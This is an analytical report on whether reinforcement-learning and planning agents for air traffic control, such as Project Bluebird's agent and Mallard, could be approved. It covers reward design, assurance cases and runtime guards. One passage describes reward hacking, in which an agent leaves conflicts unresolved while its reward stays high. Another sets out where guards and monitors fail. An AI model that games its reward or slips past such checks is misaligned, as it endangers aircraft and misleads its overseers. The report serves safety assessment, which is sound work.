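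The binding rules are in Regulation 2015/340, on controllers' licences. To keep the right to work particular sectors, a controller has to work a minimum number of hours there, take refresher training and pass regular assessments. A break of more than 90 days suspends that right until the provider has checked the controller's competence. These rules suit a job in which time on duty guarantees practice. But if an agent resolves the conflicts, a controller could meet the minimum hours without resolving any. Authorities could close this gap by also requiring controllers to resolve a minimum number of conflicts by hand.

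SESAR JU expects competence schemes to evolve so that controllers gain and retain the right skills, including an "expert-user-level" understanding of AI. How much theory this requires is disputed. Baumgartner and Malakis wonder whether controllers should learn about topics such as overfitting and hyper-parameter selection (choosing the settings for training a model). IFATCA's committee reports that controllers do not want training in how to program the tool. In the first scenario, the controller needed to know only that the tool was unreliable in winds above 95 knots.

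### Remedies and their costs

IFATCA's policy is that controllers should take a refresher course at least once a year and that the result should not affect their right to work. Controllers can then practise without fear of losing that right, but a provider that discovers a serious loss of skill needs a separate assessment before it can act.

If a centre with 200 controllers added two simulator days a year for each of them, the training would take 400 working days. That equals about 2.2 full-time controllers at 180 days each, plus instructors and simulator time. SESAR JU's productivity estimate for existing tools was worth about 3 to 11 controllers at a centre of that size, so the training could use up between a fifth and nearly three-quarters of the gain. At 40 conflicts per simulator day, it would replace only 80 of the 4,050 conflicts that each controller no longer resolves. Instructors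 would have to concentrate those 80 on tool failures and situations that the controller seldom handles.

**Manual work.** The provider could also switch the tool off for some shifts. In the earlier example of 15 aircraft with the tool and 12 without it, working one shift in ten by hand lowers the average to 14.7, a loss of a tenth of the extra capacity. Doing this only at quiet times would lose less capacity, but controllers would get no practice with the heavy traffic that makes a failure dangerous.

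If a provider does not offer the necessary training and controllers' skills decline, IFATCA wants it to reduce traffic to match their new skill level when the system fails. That works only if the provider keeps updating its figure for how many aircraft controllers can handle unaided. A controller who could handle 12 unaided when the tool was introduced might manage only 10 three years later, and a safety assessment that still assumed 12 would be wrong even if the software had not changed.

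## Can an agent trained by trial and error comply?

An agent trained by trial and error cannot yet comply if it is to issue clearances by itself. One such agent, from Project Bluebird, can guide two simulated aircraft along their routes with few instructions. When it also has to keep them apart, it issues far too many instructions and occasionally lets the aircraft get too close. Such an agent could meet more of the expectations as an adviser to a controller, but neither EASA nor Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has a settled way to approve one.

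### From traffic to an instruction

*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent and its training. Every six seconds, as often as British radar updates, a simulator gives the agent ten numbers, which make up the state. Four describe each of the two aircraft: how far it would have to turn to reach the next point on its route, how far it would have to turn to reach the point after that, its distance from the centre of the route, and the time since its last instruction. The other two are the bearing and distance from one aircraft to the other.

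The agent then picks one of five actions. It can turn either aircraft left or right by 10 degrees, or do nothing. A neural network with two layers of 64 units converts the ten numbers into a probability for each action. Engineers call this mapping from state to action the policy.

During training, a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each state. The training algorithm favours actions that lead to more reward than this estimate. The agent first practised following routes for 2 million steps. The designers then added a penalty for coming close to the other aircraft and trained the agent for another 30 million steps, which took about 60 hours on one server.

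### What the reward teaches

The agent learns whatever earns the most reward, so the designers' safety priorities have to be in the formula. A simple version for one encounter could be:

R = −(a × L + b × D + c × N)

L is 1 if the aircraft lose separation and 0 if they don't, D is the delay in minutes, and N is the number of instructions. The designer chooses the weights a, b and c.

Suppose A and B are expected to pass 6 NM apart, but the wind is uncertain and there is a 1% chance that they will pass closer than 5 NM. The last three columns give each option's average reward under different weights, with b always 1.

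| Option | Chance of losing separation | Delay | Instructions | a = 100, c = 0.1 | a = 10,000, c = 0.01 | a = 10,000, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both alone | 1% | None | 0 | **−1.00** | −100.00 | −100.00 |
| Turn B, then turn it back | 0.01% | 1 minute | 2 | −1.21 | −2.02 | **−2.20** |
| Steer B with small corrections | 0.01% | 30 seconds | 12 | −1.71 | **−1.62** | −2.70 |

With the first set of weights, the agent learns to accept the 1% risk. When each minute of delay counts for 1 point, a penalty of 100 is too low, because it has to exceed about 121 before turning B is worthwhile. With the second set, the penalty per instruction is so small that the agent issues 12 instructions to save half a minute. Only the third set leads the agent to do what a controller probably would.

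Even with the third set, the agent would accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of losing separation to save more than a minute of delay. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping a measure of expected safety violations below a fixed limit. An authority could examine that limit directly, although it would still apply to an average over simulated traffic.

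The Bluebird reward is more sophisticated than this formula. It penalises the agent as soon as the aircraft are on course to come too close to each other without further instructions. This matches how controllers plan, and it gives the agent feedback before separation is lost.

But the penalty rises smoothly as the predicted separation shrinks, with no jump at the legal minimum. When the aircraft are 20 NM apart, the agent loses only 0.05 points more per step for a predicted separation of 4.9 NM than for one of 5.1 NM. It loses 0.06 for flying 1.5 NM off the centre of the route. At the end of each episode, the agent can also earn a bonus of 35 points for leaving the sector correctly, staying inside its boundaries and issuing fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft. It can earn the full bonus even if the aircraft lost separation during the episode.

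### Merging small turns

The agent turns aircraft only 10 degrees at a time, which is a practical problem. A controller can order a 70-degree turn in one instruction, but the agent needs seven, and the pilot would have to read back each one.

The designers dealt with this in two steps. They first added a penalty that is largest just after an instruction and fades over the next minute. Before weighting, the penalty totals 11.5 points for seven turns in a row and 38.5 for seven turns a minute apart, so the agent learns to issue its instructions in bursts.

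The second step, online action-stacking, merges each burst into one clearance. When the trained agent chooses a 10-degree right turn, the software holds it back, updates the aircraft's assigned heading but not its position, and runs the agent again. It keeps adding turns in the same direction until the agent chooses to do nothing or to instruct the other aircraft. The pilot then receives a single clearance, such as a right turn of 70 degrees.

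Carvell and colleagues tested each version on 100 half-hour episodes with two aircraft. For comparison, they trained agents that could order any turn up to 90 degrees directly, which gave them 37 possible actions instead of five.

| Task | Version | Average instructions | Episodes with lost separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the route | No penalty for instructions | 113.0 | Not part of the task |
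| Follow the route | Penalty | 14.5 | Not part of the task |
| Follow the route | Penalty and stacking | 7.2 | Not part of the task |
| Follow the route | 37 actions | 6.3 | Not part of the task |
| Follow the route and keep apart | Penalty and stacking | 81.2 | 1 |
| Follow the route and keep apart | 37 actions | 126.3 | 9 |

Stacking works well for following a route. The agent that uses it gives 7.2 instructions, which is not significantly more than the 6.3 given by the agent with 37 actions. That agent needed more training to succeed reliably.

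The results for keeping aircraft apart are much weaker. The agent gave an average of 81.2 instructions to only two aircraft, or one every 22 seconds. That is about 41 per aircraft, above the designers' limit of 30. At that rate, a sector with 12 aircraft would need more than 80 minutes of radio time every half hour if each instruction and readback took ten seconds. The paper illustrates this version with an episode that needed only seven instructions and kept the aircraft 18 NM apart, which is far better than the version's average.

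One loss of separation in 100 episodes is also far too many, and the result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7%. The agent with 37 actions did worse, but the comparison used only one trained agent of each kind, so luck in training may explain part of the difference.

These were small experiments. The policy network has only about 5,000 weights, and 60 hours on one server is very little computing for a modern AI system. The figures show what designers have demonstrated with this agent, but a larger effort might improve them quickly, so they are poor evidence of what learned agents could eventually do.

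Stacking also gives the policy combinations of position and heading that it may rarely have encountered. In training, an aircraft flies on for six seconds between one small turn and the next, but during stacking its position stays the same. A developer would have to test the policy and the stacking software together, because pilots would receive their combined output.

### Other obstacles to approval

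**Opaque policies.** How opaque a network is depends partly on how many inputs it has, and this one has only ten. If engineers divided each input into ten ranges, there would be 10 billion combinations, and a computer could calculate the agent's choice for every one. This would be a useful check, although it would not show where a sequence of choices leads. Describing traffic of 15 aircraft in the same way takes 270 numbers, which gives too many combinations for any computer to go through.

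*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) makes the same point about algorithms. Some reinforcement learning methods store a value for every combination of state and action in a table that people can inspect, but these methods work only for small problems. Methods for larger problems rely on approximation, usually with neural networks, and are harder to explain and predict.

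The Bluebird experiments with two aircraft use a simplified simulator. Both aircraft are Boeing 757-300s at flight level 300, and the agent receives no information about speed, altitude or wind. In the crossing conflict between A and B, the danger arises because B is flying 60 knots faster than A, and this agent has no input showing that difference.

Kent and colleagues note that designers often simplify the environment to get training to converge at all. Most of the earlier agents that Carvell and colleagues reviewed could not order climbs or descents, and one could only change an aircraft's speed. Ribeiro and colleagues want applicants to show that the simulated environment, aircraft and actions correspond to the real ones.

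Rare events are hard to learn by trial and error because the agent has to experience them. Thirty million steps amount to about 100,000 half-hour episodes. If a dangerous combination of events occurs on average once in 100,000 episodes, the agent has a 37% chance of never encountering it in training. Designers can stage such events more often, but only the ones they have thought of.

**Behaviour outside the training conditions.** A policy produces an output for any input, even one unlike anything in its training. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study based on the Bluebird agent, describes a hypothetical supervised trial at NATS's London centre. The agent would have been trained on complete, clean data, but in operation it would depend on radar feeds and flight plans that can be late, noisy or missing. The agent might not detect the difference, and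 the controller might not notice it either.

The case study suggests warning signals that software could monitor: how far each input differs from the training data, how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible actions, and whether the critic's estimate of future reward suddenly falls. None of these signals measures danger directly. The critic's estimate could fall because of a coming delay, and a policy can assign 99% probability to a bad action.

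### What a saliency map can explain

Several researchers have tried to explain the decisions of learned agents. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained an agent to steer one aircraft across a 40 by 40 NM square, around a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step, the agent turns the aircraft 5 degrees left or right or holds its heading. The network estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the total reward to expect after taking it, and the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value.

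To explain the choices, the researchers use a saliency map. It shows how much the highest Q-value would change if each input changed slightly:

Saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

The state s consists of the aircraft's position and heading, its distance to the target, and the coordinates of the no-fly zone. The display is a bar chart with one bar per input. In a sample flight, the bars for the no-fly zone were highest as the aircraft passed the zone, and the bar for the distance to the target was highest near the end. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the agent's attention from safety to its goal.

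This explanation may be wrong, because the formula measures how much each input affects the expected reward, and the inputs that affect it most may not be the ones that decide the action. Suppose the Q-values are 100 for turning left, 97 for holding and 98 for turning right. Moving the target slightly further away lowers all three by 10, so distance gets a tall bar, but the agent still turns left. A slight change of heading instead lowers the value for left by 1 and raises the value for right by 3. The agent then turns right, but heading gets a bar only a tenth as high. A map of the difference between the Q-values of the two best actions would avoid this particular error.

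The no-fly zone also stays in the same place throughout, so the network never learned what a different position would mean, and its response to such a change is weak evidence of why it avoids the zone. The distance to the target follows from the aircraft's position, yet the map is computed as if the distance could change separately. The height of a bar depends on the units used. Expressing the heading in radians instead of degrees would make its gradient about 57 times larger.

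Mehmeti and colleagues call the map a preliminary approach and plan to add others, including counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the decision. In the Bluebird case study's example, the agent would not have recommended turning A if B had been 5 NM further away. An engineer can test that claim by moving B in the simulator and running the policy again, which makes it much easier to meet EASA's requirement that explanations be valid. Such an explanation is also closer to how controllers talk about traffic, but it does not establish that the turn was a good idea.

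### The assurance argument

EASA's learning assurance first covered supervised learning, where developers can compare each output with a correct label. An agent trained by trial and error often has no single correct action to compare against. A 10-degree turn may be sensible or dangerous depending on what follows, so the evidence has to come from whole sequences of actions.

Imrie and colleagues, who work at the University of York, have adapted an existing method for this purpose. The original, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), guides developers in building a safety argument for supervised learning. The new version, AMLAS-RL, keeps its six stages. For a conflict-resolution agent, they might look like this:

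| Stage | Evidence | For a conflict-resolution agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the agent | The highest acceptable rate of lost separation in a named sector |
| Safety requirements | Requirements that engineers can implement and test | Limits on predicted separation, instructions and exit errors |
| Data management | Plans for training, internal testing and independent verification | Traffic, winds and failures to simulate, and proof that the simulator is accurate |
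| Model learning | Development log, trained agent and internal results | The reward formula, every change to it and the reasons |
| Verification | Results from a separate team | Random traffic, plus difficult cases that the developers have not seen |
| Deployment | Integration tests and a log of faulty behaviour | Tests with live data feeds and controllers, with whole sequences recorded |

The developers should not see the verification plan while they build the agent, because an agent can earn reward in ways its designers did not intend (reward hacking). An agent penalised heavily for issuing instructions might leave a conflict until another controller has to deal with it. Its total reward would be high, so only tests that measure something other than reward would reveal the problem.

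Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, collide with an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no longer than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the destination 60.2% of the time, collided in 7.6% of missions and averaged 15.94 steps in unsafe zones. The verification team's 500 random trials gave similar results. The team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. It reached its destination in 57.6% of them and averaged 23.48 steps in unsafe zones, so it failed two of the three requirements.

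This demonstrates well why random tests are not enough, but the statistics need more care. A result of 60.2% in 1,000 trials does not establish a true rate of at least 60%, and the fall to 57.6% could be chance. An average of 15.94 steps also does not show that each mission stayed below 20. Similarly, in air traffic control, an average distance of 12 NM between passing aircraft would not show that every pair kept the required separation.

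AMLAS-RL leaves open how much evidence is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues propose four classes, based on how severe the worst foreseeable outcome is and how much authority the software has. Applicants in each class would also have to meet all the requirements of the lower classes. They rate autonomous air traffic control as highly safety-critical. They also warn that retraining can completely change the relation between inputs and actions, so the provider would have to certify a new model.

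*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes four building blocks in EASA's proposed Issue 03: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human-centred design and safety risk mitigation. AMLAS-RL would supply much of the AI assurance and part of the trustworthiness analysis. It offers little on human-centred design, so a provider would still need separate evidence that controllers can understand and supervise the agent.

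### Guards that check each instruction

A developer who cannot prove that an agent always behaves safely can add a runtime guard, separate software that checks the agent's output before it takes effect. In one type, which Imrie and colleagues call post-shielding, the guard replaces a dangerous action with a predefined safe one. Ribeiro and colleagues describe another type, which only alerts a human.

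For a conflict-resolution agent, the guard could simulate each proposed clearance and block any that would bring two aircraft too close. Engineers can write the guard as conventional software, trace it to requirements and test it in the usual way. It can then guarantee that no clearance it passes will cause a loss of separation within the simulated period, as long as the data are right, the wind stays within the assumed limits and the crews respond as expected.

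How useful the guard is depends on how accurate the prediction is. Suppose the errors in predicted separation follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 NM. To keep the risk of a loss of separation below 1 in 1,000 for each approved clearance, the guard must require a predicted separation of about 8.1 NM. It would therefore block the 5-degree turn for B, which is predicted to give 6.8 NM. If the standard deviation were 0.5 NM, the threshold would fall to about 6.5 NM and the guard would allow the turn.

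A guard that only checks proposals also cannot detect when the agent fails to give a necessary clearance. If the agent does nothing about A and B, there is no instruction to block. To notice the omission, the guard would have to monitor all the traffic, like a conventional conflict detector, and a person or a system would still have to find a solution.

Blocking an instruction can also be unsafe, because B keeps flying towards A, whereas a delivery vehicle could stop. If the guard rejects the agent's last proposal three minutes before the aircraft are closest, the controller has three minutes to understand the situation and act. Clearances that are safe individually can also, in sequence, leave an aircraft with no good options.

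The guard and the agent may also fail for the same reason. Suppose the agent proposes an unsafe clearance once in 1,000 proposals and the guard misses 1% of the unsafe ones. If the failures are independent, an unsafe clearance gets through once in 100,000 proposals. But if 10% of the unsafe proposals come from a wrong altitude that the guard also uses, and the guard misses all of those, one gets through about once in 9,200. Giving the guard separate surveillance data would help more than a better algorithm.

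A guard can therefore reduce the evidence needed about the agent, as EASA's guidance on safeguards allows, but it shifts much of the burden of proof to the prediction, the data and the fallback. The provider must also show that the agent performs well enough that the guard rarely has to intervene, because controllers would otherwise spend their time dealing with blocked proposals.

### How current agents measure up

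The Bluebird agent and Mehmeti and colleagues' agent are small research prototypes. Other groups have trained agents for more demanding traffic. One that Carvell and colleagues reviewed could change the heading, level and speed of several aircraft, although its reward penalised only actual losses of separation. The following comparison of the two prototypes with the European expectations is based on what their designers have published.

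| Expectation | Evidence so far | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No learning in service | Engineers can freeze the policy after training | Easy to meet |
| Declared operating conditions | Clear, but limited to one or two aircraft in artificial airspace | Partly met |
| Proof of safe performance | One loss of separation in 100 episodes for the Bluebird agent; one sample flight for the other | Not met |
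| Instructions that suit voice control | 7.2 per episode for following routes, 81.2 when also keeping aircraft apart | Met only for the simpler task |
| Explanations for controllers | Saliency maps of doubtful validity, with no reported test on controllers | Not met |
| Explanations for engineers and investigators | They can inspect the reward and replay decisions, but not read the reasoning from the weights | Partly met |
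| Safe response to failure | Proposals for guards and monitoring, but no demonstration with either agent | Not met |
| Effective human oversight | Possible if a controller approves each clearance, but untested | Not yet shown |
| The controller makes the decision, as IFATCA requires | Depends on how the provider uses the agent | Met if it only advises |

More training and computing power could improve several of these results, especially the number of instructions and how often aircraft lose separation. They would not by themselves provide valid explanations, evidence about rare events, or evidence about how controllers behave when the agent is wrong.

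The rules are also incomplete. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA's proposed specifications do not yet cover reinforcement learning. The Bluebird case study finds no established route to approval in Britain and presents its imagined trial as a way to gather the missing evidence. In that trial, a controller would accept, change or reject every recommendation, and only the controller would speak to pilots. A learned agent could plausibly enter control rooms first as this kind of adviser, with conventional software checking its proposals and sector capacity set at a level the controller can manage without it.

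## Can an agent that plans and simulates comply?

In principle, an agent that plans meets more of the expectations than one trained by trial and error. Project Bluebird's Agent Mallard, for example, follows rules that people can read and tests every plan in a simulator before acting on it. It also tries to keep aircraft on courses that would stay safe for a while without further instructions. But its designers have published no systematic test results, and its safety depends on the accuracy of the simulator, which is partly learned from data.

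Kent and colleagues criticise many proposed agents as opaque, citing EASA's first AI roadmap and IFATCA's 2022 paper on the challenges of AI. They also criticise earlier rules-based agents, which were readable but usually assumed that a standard manoeuvre would be safe in a familiar situation. NASA researchers ran such agents in large simulations to study procedures, but the agents themselves did not simulate their decisions before acting. Mallard simulates every decision before acting on it.

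### Flying in lanes

Mallard works only in systemised airspace, where aircraft follow fixed, satellite-guided routes and controllers seldom need to turn them onto other headings. Each route has a centreline and one lane 3.5 NM to either side. The agent can resolve a conflict by moving a flight to a different lane, changing its level or adjusting its speed, a much smaller set of options than 72 headings for every aircraft.

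The two outer lanes are 7 NM apart. The navigation standard for these routes, RNAV1, allows an aircraft to be 1 NM off its lane. If two aircraft in opposite lanes both drift inwards by that much, the distance between them is:

7 − 1 − 1 = 5 NM

This is exactly the usual separation minimum. A flight on the centreline is only 3.5 NM from either lane, and that distance could shrink to 1.5 NM. Both flights therefore have to move when they meet head-on.

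Kent and colleagues say that RNAV1 guarantees the 5 NM, but the standard requires aircraft to stay within 1 NM for only 95% of their flying time. If errors followed a normal distribution and aircraft only just met the standard, about 1 pair in 360 would pass closer than 5 NM. Aircraft with satellite guidance usually fly far more accurately than the standard requires, but a developer would still need either data on real deviations to support the claim or slightly wider lanes.

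### The planning cycle

Mallard repeats the same cycle every few seconds. It first plans each flight, including those due to enter the sector within 15 minutes, as if there were no other traffic. In this plan, the aircraft climbs to its preferred level, follows its route, and descends as late as possible to the exit level agreed with the next sector.

The agent then simulates up to an hour of traffic several times. One run assumes that everything goes as forecast, while others vary the wind or delay the pilots' responses. Another test assumes that all radio contact fails and every aircraft continues on its last clearance for 15 minutes. If two aircraft come too close in any run, Mallard changes part of the plan and simulates again. Once every run is safe, it issues each clearance when it is due.

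The radio test forces Mallard to act early. Two aircraft flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 NM per minute, so if they share a route and a level, they fail the test while still about 230 NM apart. This strictness matches NATS training. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that trainee controllers learn to give instructions that should keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow.

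The test also helps with the problem of how to stop the system safely, which Article 14 of the AI Act raises. If Mallard fails, aircraft continue on their last clearances, just as they would after a radio failure. If the simulation was right, a controller taking over should therefore have up to 15 minutes before any two aircraft come too close. Kent and colleagues present the test only as protection against lost communication, but it could become one of their best arguments for approval.

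Mallard links its clearances to events instead of clock times. Each planned action has a trigger condition, an instruction, and a completion condition that shows whether the aircraft has carried out the instruction. Suppose two flights 225 NM apart on the same route have moved to opposite lanes. They are forecast to pass each other in 15 minutes and should then return to the centreline. A plan based on the clock might bring them back after 15.5 minutes. If the wind cuts their combined speed from 900 to 850 knots, they will still be 5.4 NM short of passing when they turn into each other's path. Mallard waits until surveillance data show that they have passed. If a trigger never occurs, the simulation shows that the flight will miss its exit conditions, and the agent plans again.

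### Repairing a conflict

When a simulation finds a conflict, Mallard classifies it by whether the two aircraft are level, climbing or descending, by the angle between their tracks, and by which is faster. The scheme has four vertical, three directional and three speed categories, which makes 36 combinations. Each class has its own ranked list of remedies, based on interviews with controllers. For an overtaking conflict, for example, the list favours a change of speed or a temporary move to another lane. The general library is short:

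| Rank | Strategy | What the aircraft do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same-side offset | Both move to the lane on their own right, or both to their own left |
| 2 | Descent | One goes below the level of the conflict |
| 3 | Climb | One goes above it, if no lower level is free |
| 4 | Exchange levels | They move apart sideways, climb or descend past each other, and rejoin their routes |
| 5 | Match speed and trail | One follows the other at the same speed |
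| 6 | Others | Further strategies and variants of these |

Three techniques limit how much of the plan has to change. Causal attribution traces the conflict to the planned actions in force at the time, such as "hold level 360". Plan splicing replaces only those actions and keeps the rest of each flight's plan. One-way constraints stop Mallard from reversing a repair. If it has moved a flight to the right, a later repair may not move that flight to the left until the aircraft have passed each other. Otherwise the search could alternate endlessly between two repairs, each causing the problem that the other fixes.

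Mallard deals with the earliest conflict first and tries the strategies in order, simulating the whole sector after each one. If a new conflict appears, it repairs that too. If conflicts remain after three repairs, it backtracks by undoing the latest repair and trying the next strategy. It selects the first plan that passes every test.

If nothing passes, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels at once and alerts a controller. Kent and colleagues count this fallback as a failure in their tests. It also offers limited protection because the search is most likely to fail in crowded airspace, where few levels are free, and because the published algorithm does not simulate the fallback before using it.

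### A head-on conflict, step by step

In an invented example, flight C is heading east and flight D west on the centreline of the same route, both at flight level 360 and 450 knots. They are 225 NM apart. Flight E is also heading west at flight level 360, on a parallel route 8 NM to the south, and will pass C in 12 minutes. There is no lane south of E's route.

1. The simulation shows that C and D will meet in 15 minutes. Mallard classifies the conflict as head-on, level and at similar speed, and traces it to two actions in each plan: "follow the centreline" and "hold level 360". It leaves their later descents alone.
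2. It tries the first strategy, moving both flights to the lane on their own right. C goes 3.5 NM south and D goes 3.5 NM north, so they will pass 7 NM apart.
3. The next simulation shows a new conflict, because C will now pass only 4.5 NM from E.
4. Moving C or E sideways does not help. C may not go back to the left, and E could only move towards C. Mallard therefore goes to the second strategy and has E descend to level 350.
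5. A third simulation finds no conflicts in any scenario, so Mallard accepts the plan.

The plan is safe but clumsy. C and D each need an instruction to change lanes and another to return, and E has to descend and climb back, so the plan takes six instructions to three aircraft. If D had descended to level 350 at the start, two instructions to one aircraft would have been enough. Mallard never reached this option because it searches everything that can follow from the first strategy before trying the second. It would have gone back to the conflict between C and D only if every repair for C and E had failed.

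Kent and colleagues expect that the search will usually find plans with few repairs, but acknowledge that it may miss the best plan. A well-known remedy is to try each repair on its own first, then every pair of repairs, then every set of three.

The limit of three repairs also means that if four separate conflicts appear at once and each needs its own repair, the search fails even if all four are easy to solve. Under the published algorithm, one conflict 50 minutes away could then trigger an emergency change of level now. This should be uncommon, because Mallard keeps the repairs it has already accepted and new conflicts usually appear one at a time. The designers chose the limit during testing and can raise it, but a higher limit makes the search longer.

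### How the search grows

If each conflict has b possible strategies and the search may make d repairs in a row, there are up to b^d complete combinations to simulate, plus the shorter ones.

| Strategies per conflict (b) | Repairs in a row (d) | Full combinations (b^d) | Simulations in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 125 | 156 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 3,906 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,000 | 1,111 |
| 10 | 5 | 100,000 | 111,111 |

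Mallard simulates traffic in BluebirdDT, the project's digital twin of the airspace that NATS controls from its London centre. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) gives its top speed as 200 times real time. At that speed, an hour of traffic takes 18 seconds to simulate. Running 156 such simulations, enough to test each plan against only one scenario, takes about 47 minutes, but the planning cycle is supposed to repeat every few seconds.

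The worst case should be rare, because one-way constraints rule out many combinations and the search stops at the first safe plan. Simulating a single sector may also be much faster than running the whole digital twin, and Kent and colleagues plan to test several strategies at the same time on different processor cores. But they give no running times, and a provider would need to know the longest as well as the average, because the search takes longest when traffic is most complicated.

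Another Bluebird agent has already had this difficulty. According to CANSO, the researchers had to reduce how far ahead it could plan so that it could keep up with an examination in real time. It then struggled with long-term planning and failed.

### What the simulator has to get right

A controller can check Mallard's rules by reading them, but a plan that follows the rules can still be unsafe. Suppose a flight must climb 3,000 feet in the next two minutes to pass 1,000 feet above crossing traffic. The simulator predicts a climb of 1,800 feet per minute, so the plan satisfies the rules. The real aircraft is heavier than usual and climbs at only 1,300 feet per minute, so it ends up 400 feet short and loses separation, even though every rule worked as intended.

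Varying the conditions in the simulation protects against some of these errors, but random scenarios can miss a danger. Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a loss of separation, and Mallard tests it in 20 random scenarios. The chance that all 20 look safe is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Searching makes this worse, because Mallard tries plans until one passes. If ten different plans each carried the same 5% risk, the chance that at least one passed would be about 99%.

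Repeating the cycle corrects much of this. If Mallard draws 20 new scenarios each time, the risky plan has a 0.6% chance of surviving five more cycles. But by then a pilot may already have received the first clearance, and correcting it takes another instruction. New scenarios also do not help if the simulator makes the same error in all of them, for example by overestimating how well a certain type of aircraft climbs. Radar updates would reveal that error only once the aircraft had started to climb.

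Lanes make sideways position easy to predict, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about how fast aircraft fly, climb and descend. This is the part of BluebirdDT that uses machine learning. Pepper and colleagues took BADA, EUROCONTROL's standard model of aircraft performance, and replaced its fixed figures for airspeed, thrust and drag with a statistical model trained on past flights. They kept BADA's energy equations so that the simulated aircraft cannot do anything physically impossible. The result resembles real traffic more closely than BADA does, but it means that a readable agent relies on a learned model for its most important safety check.

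EASA's initial limits could therefore also affect Mallard. The learned model uses functional principal component analysis and Gaussian mixtures, which find patterns in unlabelled data. If EASA treated these techniques as unsupervised learning, it would at first accept them only at SWAL 4. An agent that issues clearances would probably need a stricter level.

Mallard could avoid this problem by running the safety check with conventional performance figures and cautious margins, and using the learned model only to choose efficient routes. It would then reject some safe plans, so the sector might handle slightly less traffic. The provider would still have to validate the simulator, but with methods that authorities already know.

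### Knowledge-based AI or conventional software?

Mallard itself does not learn, so EASA might not count its planning software as AI. The software could reasonably be treated as conventional, because people wrote the conflict classes, ranked strategies and trigger conditions, and an engineer can trace each clearance to the rule that produced it. The AI Act's introductory text also says that the Act's definition of AI should not cover systems that automatically follow rules defined only by people.

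But the search put together the plan for C, D and E, which nobody had written, from rules that each deal with two aircraft. Waller's slides class search methods as knowledge-based AI. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft Issue 03 distinguishes such AI from traditional programs by its ability to reach conclusions that nobody coded individually. The search does this with the strategy library as its knowledge base, so EASA would more likely than not call the planner knowledge-based AI. Together with the learned model in the simulator, the planner would make the whole system hybrid AI, EASA's term for a mixture of knowledge-based and learned AI.

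The answer affects timing, because conventional software could use established assurance methods now. EASA's proposed specifications so far cover only supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA plans to extend them to knowledge-based and hybrid systems, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Even if Mallard's developers called it conventional software, they would still face the main assurance problem of showing that the library is complete and that its rules do not combine into dangerous plans.

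### What the tests have shown so far

The evidence for Mallard comes from discussions with controllers and some early tests. In the discussions, active British controllers and instructors reviewed the conflict classes and the ranked strategies, and went through example scenarios on a simulator. Kent and colleagues report that the experts found the manoeuvres sound for the situations shown and the logic broadly similar to their own. The sessions also changed the ranking of some strategies. The paper does not give the number of participants or any ratings.

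The researchers then ran Mallard on a small selection of training scenarios with isolated conflicts. It could find conflicts and propose manoeuvres that resolved them without causing new ones. The researchers describe this as an initial indication and don't report a success rate or the number of runs or instructions. They had not yet done a systematic evaluation.

These tests could also miss unsafe plans, because Mallard plans with BluebirdDT and the researchers test it in BluebirdDT, so an error in the simulated aircraft could affect both the plan and the test. BluebirdDT partly reduces this risk for wind, because agents get only the forecast while the simulated aircraft fly in a different wind that the agents can't see. Checking Mallard's predictions against recorded flights would be a stronger test.

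There appear to be no later results for Mallard. In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues wrote that they would put it through a version of NATS's training course once it was mature. Aerospace America describes trials of Project Bluebird's most advanced agent on historical London traffic in preparation for live trials in 2026, but that agent may not be Mallard.

### Who issues the clearances?

Kent and colleagues propose two kinds of display. The detailed version, for training and review, shows the plans for the whole sector, the sequence of actions for any one flight, and a history of each conflict. A controller can move back and forth through the history to see how Mallard classified a conflict and which strategy it chose. In the example with C, D and E, the history would show that the agent accepted six instructions without trying the simpler plan.

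This record is more reliable than the saliency maps for learned agents, because it shows the steps that produced the decision. An investigator could see that the simulator expected a flight to climb at 1,800 feet per minute, but would have to examine the learned model to find out why. The record would also need to include the random scenarios for an investigator to replay the decision exactly.

The display for live work is much simpler. It shows each proposed path with the points where clearances will be due, the clearances ready for the controller to review and issue, and any conflict alerts with suggested solutions. This fits evidence that experienced controllers prefer plain displays. The designers have built prototypes of both versions but have not yet tested them with controllers.

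If the controller reviews and issues every clearance, Mallard is a Level 1B system and fits IFATCA's policy that AI should only support decisions. But the planning cycle also lets Mallard issue clearances itself when a trigger occurs. That would make it Level 2A or 2B, depending on how it shares the work with the controller.

A provider might prefer a compromise in which the controller approves a whole plan once and Mallard carries it out. In the earlier example, the controller would agree to the lane changes now, and the software would send C and D back to the centreline after they had passed. This would save work, but Mallard recalculates its plans every few seconds, so it might change a plan just after the controller approved it. The software would need to keep approved plans fixed unless they became unsafe, and clearly mark any change that needs new approval.

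### Planning compared with learning

The next table sets Mallard beside the two learned agents from the previous section.

| Expectation | What Mallard offers | Mallard | Learned agents |
|---|---|---|---|
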